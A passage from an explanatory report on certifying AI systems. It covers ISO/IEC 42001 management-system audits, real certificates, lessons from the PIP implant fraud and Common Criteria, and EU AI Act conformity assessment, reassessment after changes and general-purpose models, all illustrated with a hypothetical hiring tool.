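In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the company's management system. They read its AI policy, risk assessment and other required documents, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2, the main audit. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a visit before stage 2 that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. The certification body considers the written stage 1 report before going ahead with stage 2.

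In stage 2, the auditors find out whether people follow the documents. They interview staff, watch them work and inspect records. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires them to determine whether the client has identified the controls it needs for its risks and achieved its objectives. If one objective is that recruiters reinstate at least 18 of 20 suitable applications planted among the rejections, an auditor can look up each quarter's result. An objective to "promote responsible hiring" gives the auditor much less to check. ISO/IEC 42001 requires objectives to be measurable only where practicable.

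All of this rests on samples, and the audit leader has to remind the client of that at the closing meeting. Suppose the company made 40 releases in the past year and skipped the comparison of foreign and domestic licences in four of them. If the auditor picks n release records at random, the chance of missing all four is

C(40 − n, 4) / C(40, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five records, the chance is about 57%. With 15 it falls to about 14%. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the company never skips a step, though it is better evidence that the company does not skip most of them.

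When auditors find a fault, they record it as a nonconformity against a specific requirement. Suppose the company's procedure forbids any release with a gap of more than five percentage points between groups, but a manager shipped one with a gap of twenty. The auditors can cite the company's rule. If the procedure set no limit, they would have to argue that the company's risk evaluation was inadequate, which is harder.

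The client must analyse the cause of a nonconformity and propose a correction, because the auditors are not allowed to suggest either. If the nonconformity is major, the certification body has to verify the correction before it issues a certificate. If it is minor, the certification body only needs to accept the client's plan, so a newly certified company may still have known faults. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on certification.

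The auditors consider whether the management system can keep the company within the law. According to a note in the clauses, this is not a check of legal compliance, so the audit does not establish that any particular rejection was lawful.

### When a client withholds code or data

Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client must withhold any information as confidential. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code, raw data, and records about the design and effectiveness of controls as examples. The body then decides whether it can still audit the management system adequately. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access.

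The access an auditor needs depends on the control. An auditor can confirm that the tool strips out hidden text by submitting an application that contains some, without reading any code. To check that the company's training records include enough people who trained abroad, the auditor needs the data or a trustworthy summary. The company might show the records on its own premises with the names removed.

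The clause doesn't specify how much access is enough, so one certification body may proceed where another would refuse. A certificate doesn't have to note that the client withheld something, and the audit report is normally confidential. A buyer who wants to know what the auditors were unable to see has to ask the supplier.

### How much time the auditors have

ISO/IEC 42006 sets audit time mainly by the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and by the organisation's roles. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the baseline figures. A "producer" in the table handles the full cycle of designing, developing, testing and deploying an AI product:

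| Role | 11–15 people | 16–25 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI user | 4 auditor days | 4.5 auditor days |
| AI developer or provider | 4 | 4.5 |
| AI producer | 6 | 7 |
| Several roles | 8 | 9.5 |

Suppose the company has 12 engineers and testers who work full-time on the tool, four support staff who spend half their time on it, and four half-time contractors. Part-time work counts in proportion, so the total is 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 people. The company builds the tool, supplies it as a service and, as the auditor discovered, uses it for its own hiring. Because the company has several roles, the audit requires 9.5 auditor days. If the company left out the contractors, it would count 14 people and the audit would require only 8. Sensiba lists undercounting outside staff among the common mistakes.

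The certification body can adjust the baseline. The final draft of the standard (ISO, 2025) has a mandatory annex with factors for adjusting it and separate rules for surveillance, recertification and extensions of scope. A common rule of thumb for other management systems is that each surveillance audit takes about a third of the initial time, which would be a little over three days here, and recertification takes about two-thirds.

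At eight hours a day, 9.5 days come to 76 hours. If the company applies all 38 controls in Annex A, that allows two hours for each and leaves no time for the main clauses or for writing the report. Checking by hand whether the tool had read 3,000 applications correctly, at a minute each, would take 50 hours. Auditors cannot thoroughly test the product in this time, and the rules for management system audits do not require them to. Manimbo (2026), in *Understanding ISO 42001*, writes that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". Manimbo leads AI certification at Schellman, the body that certified Amazon Web Services (AWS).

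Each auditor must also have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training in auditing. Together, the team must be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. Experienced AI auditors are still scarce, so during a transition period that runs into 2027, team leaders can count audits of information security systems as experience instead of AI audits.

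### Surveillance and recertification

A certificate normally lasts three years. Surveillance audits must take place at least once every calendar year except the year of recertification, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Surveillance need not cover the whole system, but it always includes internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes, and how the client advertises its certificate. The recertification audit covers the whole system again.

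Between visits, the client must report changes that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The rule's examples include new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new AI model. If the company replaced its ranking model in February with another firm's language model, it might be able to wait until the autumn audit to mention the change. Product certification is stricter and requires the client to report modifications to the product without delay.

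The certification body can also audit before the next planned visit, at short notice or unannounced, to investigate a complaint. If a complaint concerns a certified client, the body has to consider whether the client's management system is working, so an applicants' association with evidence of unfair rejections can send it to the body. The body can suspend a certificate for serious or persistent failures, usually for up to six months, and then withdraw it or reduce its scope. A PDF of the certificate on a supplier's website will not show these changes, but the certification body must tell anyone who asks whether the certificate is still valid.

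### Reading real certificates

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, is a good certificate to practise reading because most of the important details fit on one page.

| Line | Entry | What a buyer should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | All AI-based automation products delivered to customers, including AI agents, the company's own models and other firms' language models | Broad, but with no mention of what customers use them for |
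| Hosting | Clouds from Amazon and Google that Automation Anywhere manages | A customer who runs the software on its own computers should ask whether the scope covers it |
| Roles | AI provider and AI user | The scope includes models the company built itself, so why not AI developer as well? |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Ask for this version and the current one |
| Dates | 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | The first surveillance audit was due by October 2026 |
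| Location | Headquarters in San José, California | Ask about work done at other offices |

The question about roles is worth asking because roles affect which controls apply and how long the audit takes. The answer may be simple, since companies and auditors do not always use ISO's terms in the same way.

The scope includes language models that Automation Anywhere obtains through Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex. A-LIGN audited how Automation Anywhere manages its own products, including the risks of relying on those suppliers. The audit did not cover how OpenAI or Google trained the models.

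The small print forbids any suggestion that the company's products, processes or services are certified, whether "in-scope or outside of the scope". A-LIGN also forbids using its mark on products or with documents about them. This is somewhat stricter than the general rule in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which allows a statement about the management system on removable packaging but treats labels fixed to a product as part of the product. The rules were evidently written for physical products. A sensible equivalent for software is to let the company mention the certificate on the corporate pages of its website but keep the mark off the ranking tool's login screen, where a recruiter would take it for approval of the tool.

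ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids clients from implying that a certificate covers activities or sites outside its scope, and from putting the mark on laboratory test reports. If the certification body reduces the scope, the client must change its advertising to match. The body must act against misleading use, for instance by demanding a correction, suspending the certificate or publishing the breach.

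AWS's certification shows why it matters which services a certificate covers. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* names four services that were covered when AWS announced the certification in November 2024: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for companies; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The four did not include Rekognition, which analyses images and faces, or SageMaker, which customers use to build their own models. AWS may have extended the list since then, and the current certificate would show any additions.

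Patil also reports that the surveillance audit of November 2025 produced no findings, which means the auditors recorded no faults in the parts of the management system they sampled. The services may still have produced many errors that year.

Customers do not inherit the certificate either. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* says they are "not automatically certified by association", though the AWS certificate may make their own easier to obtain. An employer could sort job applications with an Automation Anywhere agent that relies on Bedrock. Schellman would have audited AWS's management system and A-LIGN would have audited Automation Anywhere's, but nobody would have examined the employer's use of the agent.

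The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025, but no scope, services, role or version of the statement of applicability. The date is when the entry was created or renewed, which may not be when the certificate began. To see the scope, a buyer has to get the certificate from Anthropic's Trust Center.

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer plans to a different article. Users should therefore not assume that the certificate applies equally to business and personal accounts. The register entry does not show where the certificate's coverage ends.

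Certificates now exist for tools much like the one in the example. Fountain, which sells hiring software, received one in April 2026 with a scope that includes Anna, an AI recruiter that screens and evaluates candidates. Eightfold AI (2025), another hiring company, reports certification as a developer of AI systems, a provider of AI services and a consumer of other firms' AI, which is a wider set of roles than Automation Anywhere's certificate covers. Like any management system certificate, neither shows how often the tool rejects suitable people.

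### Whether certification helps with unforeseen uses

There is a good case for valuing these certificates despite their limits. A product test can cover only the uses that someone listed. For a use like the charity's, the best protection is probably an organisation that can notice problems and correct them. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check for much of what this requires, such as monitoring, complaint handling and someone with the authority to stop the system.

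The argument is a better reason to have a capable organisation than to rely on a certificate. A company can monitor diligently for the wrong signals, such as server failures, and never check who its customers are. It may also notice an unforeseen use and decide the revenue is worth the trouble. So it matters whether certified organisations get better results than others.

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to answer that. It appeared in December 2023, and even AWS's early certificate has not yet completed its first three-year cycle. Older management system standards offer some evidence.

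*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Adopters were far more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot rule out that better-managed companies were more likely to adopt the standard. For an applicant, the injury figures are more relevant than the sales figures because they concern harm to people.

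ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is a closer comparison because it deals with harm to outsiders. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution rules. But facilities that differ greatly can show a buyer the same certificate. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found better environmental performance at certified facilities that put the standard thoroughly into practice than at those that did so superficially.

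The auditor's incentives also affect how far a certificate can be trusted. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat measurements by others. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certification body. Accreditation rules on impartiality are meant to counter the resulting pressure, but they leave the payment arrangement in place.

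The French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly this can go. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under EU law. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before each audit. Around 300,000 women received PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 found them at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

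TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records could have revealed the fraud, because PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French regulators uncovered the fraud in a 2010 inspection, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

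The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time did not generally require certification bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, including tests on samples.

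The PIP case counts against the argument about unforeseen uses because PIP's managers were able to notice the problem, but had created it themselves and used their organisation to conceal it. An audit of procedures protects well against muddle and forgetfulness, but much less against managers who want to deceive the auditor. The case does not show that certified companies are often fraudulent.

An AI company could commit a similar fraud by keeping excellent test records for one model and supplying customers with a cheaper one. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not necessarily expose this. The auditors agree their dates with the client in advance, and a guide from the company normally accompanies them. The rules allow unannounced audits in response to complaints, changes or a suspension, but do not require one in every cycle.

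An auditor can check in a few minutes whether the software customers are using is the software that was tested. The auditor picks a release from the test records and asks an engineer to show that its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, matches that of the software now running for customers. This does roughly what inspecting PIP's invoices would have done. It works best if the auditor chooses the customer account and watches the engineer calculate the code.

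A buyer worried about unforeseen uses can also ask the supplier when customers last used the tool for something it had not planned, when it found out, and when it stopped or assessed that use. If the supplier took two days each time, that record is better evidence than its certificate. A supplier with thousands of customers that has never found an unexpected use probably isn't checking for them.

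## Assessing the system itself and reassessing it after a change

A management system audit examines little of the product itself. A buyer who wants to know how the ranking tool performs needs an assessment of the tool, kept current as the company changes it. Governments have run a scheme for assessing the security of software products since the 1990s. One of its best-known certificates shows how much can depend on the assessors' assumptions.

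### Common Criteria and the Windows 2000 certificate

The Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, are rules for evaluating the security of computer products. The supplier first writes a security target, which states the product's exact version and configuration, the threats it should resist, the functions that resist them, and the assumptions about the customer's staff and surroundings. A licensed laboratory examines the product against the security target. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

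Many certificates give an assurance level from 1 to 7, which buyers easily misread. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product has more security functions.

In October 2002, Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. The security target followed a standard set of requirements from the US National Security Agency. The agency wrote them for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. The assumptions included these:

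- Administrators are competent and follow the instructions.
- Users cooperate, in a benign environment.
- Any other computer that communicates with the system has the same management and the same security rules.

The assumption about other computers rules out an ordinary internet connection. Jonathan Shapiro, then a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told buyers that under these conditions they should not connect the system to the internet or run email on it.

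In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread to hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw in a network service of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The Windows 2000 security certificate was still accurate, because it had never covered attacks by hostile strangers on the network. Microsoft had released a fix in July, but customers who installed it no longer had the exact configuration on the certificate, even though the certified version was now more dangerous than the fixed one.

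Suppose the company wrote a security target for the ranking tool that included the statement "a recruiter reads every rejection." The laboratory has to check that the software enforces this if it is listed as a requirement, but takes it as given if it is listed as an assumption. A supplier can therefore make a product easier to certify by moving an item from the requirements to the assumptions, which leaves the customer to make it true. The hospital should read the assumptions first and cross out any that do not hold in its own personnel office.

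### The EU procedure for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act gives providers less room to assume that users will behave well. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", so it partly functions as a security target. But the provider must also evaluate foreseeable misuse, so the company cannot assume that recruiters will read every rejection if it can predict that some will not.

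Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment. The provider of such a system must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. In some cases the assessor must be a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

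| System | Who assesses it | Longest validity of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education and credit | The provider, by "internal control" | No certificate |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, if a notified body issues one |
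| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Four years |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | Five years |

Article 44 sets the time limits. A notified body can extend a certificate after a reassessment and can restrict, suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements.

Under internal control, the company checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after release match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. The result is a first-party declaration, however carefully the company does all this. The independent certificate for warehouse work in the running example would be voluntary and would not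 replace that declaration.

According to the recitals to the 2026 amendments, notified bodies are currently designated for only one type of system in Annex III, biometric systems. A supplier with an "AI Act certificate" for a recruitment tool must therefore have obtained it outside this procedure.

Levy and Perl report that legal scholars regard self-certification as the Act's central weakness. Market surveillance authorities can still demand the company's documentation and order it to correct or withdraw the tool, but they will usually examine the tool after customers have started using it. This helps a rejected applicant much less than an independent assessment before release would.

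### Which dates and standards apply in December 2026

None of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems bind the company yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products with their own safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the postponement was the delay in preparing technical standards.

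Systems already on the market get a grace period. Under the amendments, if the company lawfully sells one copy of the tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A customer who buys it in 2029 may therefore get a tool that nobody has assessed under the Act. The original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so offering the tool for a new purpose would probably end the exemption too. Most software changes too often to stay exempt for long, but the rule gives a supplier a reason to put off improvements.

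When the requirements take effect, harmonised standards will make compliance easier to show. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this presumption comes from the standard's citation in the EU's *Official Journal* rather than from the standard itself. Before a standard is cited, independent consultants examine an annex that maps its clauses to the law. The provider must still comply, but it no longer has to justify its whole method from scratch.

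The only such standard so far is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission cited it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated a week later, lists the other standards as still in development.

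EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17, on the provider's quality management system, so the only available presumption of compliance again concerns the organisation. If the company follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that its quality management procedures comply, but the company will still have to show by other means that the ranking tool is accurate enough and that recruiters can oversee it.

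CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, in March 2026. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) reproduces the international text without modification. This could easily mislead a buyer, because neither the European number nor the standard itself creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission cited a different standard, and the contents of this one list no annex that maps its clauses to the Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had already pointed out in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act as adopted.

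BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 in a webinar. Article 17 requires a strategy for conformity assessment, procedures for reporting serious incidents, and arrangements for communicating with authorities, and BSI found no equivalent for any of these in ISO/IEC 42001. Article 17 also requires design checks and testing for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has process requirements and controls that an organisation can select. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its work, but it has to meet the remaining requirements itself.

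### Two attempts to assess a real system

Until standards for the system itself exist, an assessor can use a catalogue of questions. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, published one in 2023 that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied an AI certification catalogue to RIOT, an art installation. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam records their face. The film continues differently depending on whether the software detects anger, fear, calm or surprise.

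The researchers chose RIOT partly because its software, EmoPy, was open-source and seemed well documented. They used the code, articles and videos they gathered as the system's documentation. Even so, they had to assume which of EmoPy's models the installation used and which emotions its developers had trained it to detect. They rated four of the six dimensions as medium risk and examined two of those.

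They concluded that reliability would be certifiable with better testing and documentation. Certifying fairness would take much more work, because the documents contained too little analysis of bias and did not define which groups to compare. Nobody could correct these faults, since the original developers had moved on.

The catalogue was thorough but slow to use, with some nearly duplicate questions and little guidance on answering them. The assessor relies on documentation and does not have to examine the code. That helps a supplier protect trade secrets, but the assessor can miss a fault that the documents do not mention.

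In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) report such a fault. They rebuilt the software so that they could test it. They then improved it with a larger model, more images and labels for sex, race and age, and assessed the new version for reliability and fairness.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Typical confidence in an answer | 27% | 79% |
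| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 70% and 66% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not reported | 7.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 46% |

With four emotions to choose from, a confidence of 25% would mean no preference. The original software was therefore almost undecided even when it was right. The published accuracy figures had not shown this, which is a good reason to test a system as well as read about it.

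The improved version met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions, including a minimum accuracy of 60%. That result is weaker than it looks because the people who judged the software had also built it, as they acknowledge. They also tested the two versions on different collections of images, so the rise in accuracy from 54% to 68% may partly reflect easier pictures. The labels for sex, race and age came from another program, which can also be wrong.

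Autischer and colleagues count the rise in average confidence from 27% to 79% as an improvement in reliability. But a system's average confidence should roughly match its accuracy, and the system with 79% confidence was right 68% of the time. If the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same test images, the software went from being far too cautious to being overconfident by about 11 percentage points. An overconfident ranking tool could do real harm because recruiters would have less reason to question it.

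The result for older people shows how much a pass can depend on the context of use. The researchers could not find more training images of people over 70, and they left the problem unsolved because this group was not the installation's main audience. They add that other settings would require a solution before certification. Still, people over 70 do visit art exhibitions, so a careful certificate would have named the age range it covered.

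The AI Act treats emotion recognition as a biometric use, and there are no harmonised standards yet for the requirements on the system itself. Unless the Commission provides common specifications instead, the provider of an emotion recognition system will need an assessment by a notified body, even if its self-assessment is perfect.

### A statistical certificate and what its bound covers

The Fraunhofer catalogue leaves the assessor to decide how good is good enough. Levy and Perl want a public authority to decide this first, by fixing an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, within which the system has to keep working. An assessor then tests the system from the outside, with no access to its code, using two statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA:

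1. The assessor draws sample inputs of one kind, such as photographs of pedestrians, and keeps those the system classifies correctly.
2. For each one, the assessor creates many slightly altered copies within the range ε, for instance with glare or a scratched lens.
3. The assessor records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer on each copy.
4. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that an alteration will cause a failure.
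5. The assessor averages the probabilities over all the sample inputs and adds a safety margin. The system passes if the total is no greater than δ.

The method keeps only inputs that the system already gets right, so the bound limits how often a small disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one, not how often the system is wrong to begin with. If the ranking tool misread every foreign forklift licence, the method would discard those applications at the first step and the tool could still pass. A buyer would also need an ordinary accuracy test.

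Levy and Perl also exclude fairness, explainability, deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range. Within that range, the bound depends on how often each condition occurs, so they propose weighting each condition's failure rate by its frequency and adding the results. Suppose the ranking tool fails on 0.1% of altered typed applications and 5% of altered scanned ones. The combined failure rate would be about 0.2% at a warehouse where 2% of applications are scans, and about 1.1% at a hospital where 20% are. With a δ of 0.5%, the same tool would pass for the warehouse and fail for the hospital.

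The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any numbers between 0 and 1. With n sample inputs and an accepted chance α of being wrong, the margin is

t = √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

The system cannot pass unless t is smaller than δ, even if the test finds no risk of failure at all. That sets a minimum sample size, which is much larger than the one for a simple run of trials without a failure:

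| Target δ | Confidence | Inputs needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 15,000 | About 300 |
| One in a billion | 99% | About 2.3 billion billion | About 4.6 billion |

A target of 1% is feasible for the ranking tool. Levy and Perl use the one-in-a-billion target in their main example, an automatic braking system for cars, but nobody could collect enough photographs to test it. They describe how an assessor would proceed but report no measurements from a braking system. They also set the target per hour of driving, while the test measures failures per altered image, so someone would have to convert one into the other.

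RoMA has done well on easier tasks. For small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, where the true probabilities can be calculated exactly, its estimates were within 1% of them and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. That error hardly matters when the target is 5%, but it is far too large when the target is one in a billion.

When testers change single letters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, language models' scores often do not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applies. The estimates can still be accurate. In one exhaustive check, they were within 0.2 percentage points of the true value. An assessor of a tool that reads job applications could report such an estimate, but not as a guaranteed bound.

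The proposal's best feature may be how it handles change. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material update or change in the range of inputs. The assessor can rerun the same automated test with the same δ and ε, so the buyer can directly compare the old and new versions.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after market entry that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the intended purpose. For the ranking tool, the definition might work out like this:

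| Change | Planned in the original assessment? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger type on the recruiter's screen | No | None on compliance | No |
| Quarterly retraining on new warehouse applications, within set limits | Yes | Small changes in accuracy | No |
| Another firm's language model replaces the ranking model | No | Accuracy, robustness and documentation all change | Yes |
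| A new button approves all rejections at once | No | Weakens human oversight | Yes |
| The company offers the tool for nursing jobs | No | New intended purpose | Yes |

The size of a code change matters little in deciding whether to reassess a system. A programmer could add the new button in an afternoon, but it would undermine the main protection for applicants.

Planning changes in advance can avoid a reassessment. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The description has to cover the effect on performance and the measures that keep the system compliant. "We may improve the model from time to time" would not be enough. The company could write that it will retrain the tool every quarter on warehouse applications only, test each version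 on 3,000 qualified applicants from each group, and keep the old version in use unless the new one's shortlisting rates for the groups are within five percentage points of each other.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a plan with the intended changes, the method for testing them and an assessment of their effects. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under internal control in the EU, by contrast, the provider approves its own plan without review by an outside authority.

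The provider also makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. Common Criteria is stricter. The supplier writes an analysis of the change's impact, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor enough to add to the existing certificate or needs a new evaluation. Similarly, under the AI Act, if a biometric system has a notified body's certificate, that body must assess any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

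Small changes can also add up. Suppose the gap between applicants who trained at home and abroad was one percentage point at the original assessment, and each release widens it by another point. A company that compares each release only with the previous one would never see a large change, but after five releases the gap would be six points, which is over the limit. The company therefore needs to compare each release with the version that was assessed.

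Bisconti and Galisai recommend writing the decision rule in advance. The rule would specify what the provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and what needs formal reassessment. A rule written before the change is harder to weaken when a release is late.

### The hospital and the landlord

If the company starts to advertise its warehouse tool to hospitals, it changes the tool's intended purpose and must assess it again for nursing once the high-risk rules apply. A hospital that uses the tool is a deployer and has to follow the instructions.

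The company might try to avoid the second assessment by describing the original purpose as "ranking job applications", which would include nursing. But the first assessment would then have had to support the claim for nursing too, and one based only on warehouse applications could not do that.

Article 25 deals with changes made by someone other than the provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that deployers take on the provider's obligations if they sell a system under their own brand, substantially modify it, or repurpose it for a high-risk use. If the hospital retrained the tool on its own nursing records, it would probably become the provider. It would then have to carry out the conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and monitor the tool. The original company would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information,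 but would no longer count as the provider of the hospital's version.

The law is less clear if the hospital uses the software to rank nurses without changing it. Article 25's clause on changing the intended purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and the recruitment tool was. The hospital would therefore become the provider only if its new use counted as a substantial modification. The definition of that term includes a modified purpose, which suggests the new use would count, but it also refers to "a change to an AI system", and the hospital has not changed the system. If the new use does not count, the hospital remains a deployer, but still breaches the Act by ignoring the company's instructions. It should ask the company for an assessment that covers nursing before it ranks any applicants.

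Annex III does not list choosing private tenants, but it does list access to essential public benefits, which may include some social housing, and evaluating people's creditworthiness. If the company or the landlord adapted the tool to predict who will pay the rent, the new use could well count as evaluating creditworthiness and therefore be high-risk. If the landlord adapted it, Article 25 could then make the landlord the provider.

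If the tool ranked tenants on some other basis, such as how long they were likely to stay, that use would probably fall outside the high-risk rules and require no conformity assessment. Data protection law and the ban on racial discrimination in housing would still apply. But a person who loses a flat because of the tool could have less protection under the AI Act than one who loses a warehouse job. A landlord who wants evidence that the tool treats tenants fairly will have to ask for it in the contract.

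## Assessing general-purpose models that have no single intended use

Suppose the company replaces its own ranking model with a language model from a large AI developer. Its recruiting tool now depends on a model that other customers use to write software, summarise medical notes and help children with homework. An assessor can still check whether the tool ranks warehouse applicants well, but the developer did not build the model for any one task, so someone assessing the model itself has no single task to judge it by.

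The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products.

### Why the usual method strains

An assessment normally starts from a context of use, but a general-purpose model has an endless number of them. Suppose that ranking job applications alone covers 400 occupations in 30 countries, each with or without a recruiter who reads the rejections, for a total of 24,000 contexts. If each took ten working days to assess, one assessor would need about 1,100 years, and the developer will probably release a new model within months.

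Testing a random sample of real conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the sample can miss rare uses. If one conversation in 100,000 is about ranking nurses, a sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none. The developer could report an excellent average without the hospital learning anything about how well the model ranks nurses.

Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, even with nominally identical settings. They would therefore test whether measured properties stay stable rather than whether each output is identical. If a screening tool shortlists a borderline applicant in 12 runs out of 20, an assessor who runs each application once will not notice that this applicant's result depends on chance.

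### Assessing each application

One response is to assess each product built on the model rather than the model itself. Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards for this. General AI standards would define the test methods and the form of the evidence, and a profile for each sector would set the limits. A recruitment profile could set the largest acceptable gap between groups of applicants, and a medical profile could use the same methods with different limits.

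This restores a context of use, so the assessor can identify the people affected. It also means the assessor tests what the customer will use. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. A weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one.

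But the company that builds the application may know little about the model. The AI Act requires the model's provider to give it documentation, including the model's intended tasks and usage policy. This documentation may not show how many foreign nursing licences were in the training data. The company can at least insist on a fixed version of the model and repeat its tests before moving to a new one.

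Separate assessments can also miss faults that many products share. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each using a different ranking tool that misses 20% of qualified applicants. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss this person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten tools use the same model and make the same errors, the chance is 20%. Each tool's test report would show a 20% miss rate in both cases, so someone has to compare the tools with each other to find the difference.

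Sometimes there is no dedicated application to assess, as when a recruiter pastes forty job applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. The employer may have taken on a provider's duties without knowing it, depending on how Article 25 of the Act applies. Bisconti and Galisai describe a similar risk among regulators, where the authority for the sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume the other is responsible.

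### Narrowing the use through policies and technical limits

A developer can also restrict how its model is used. For example, its usage policy might forbid fully automated hiring decisions, and its software can block some requests. These limits apply to every customer, including those whose purpose nobody foresaw.

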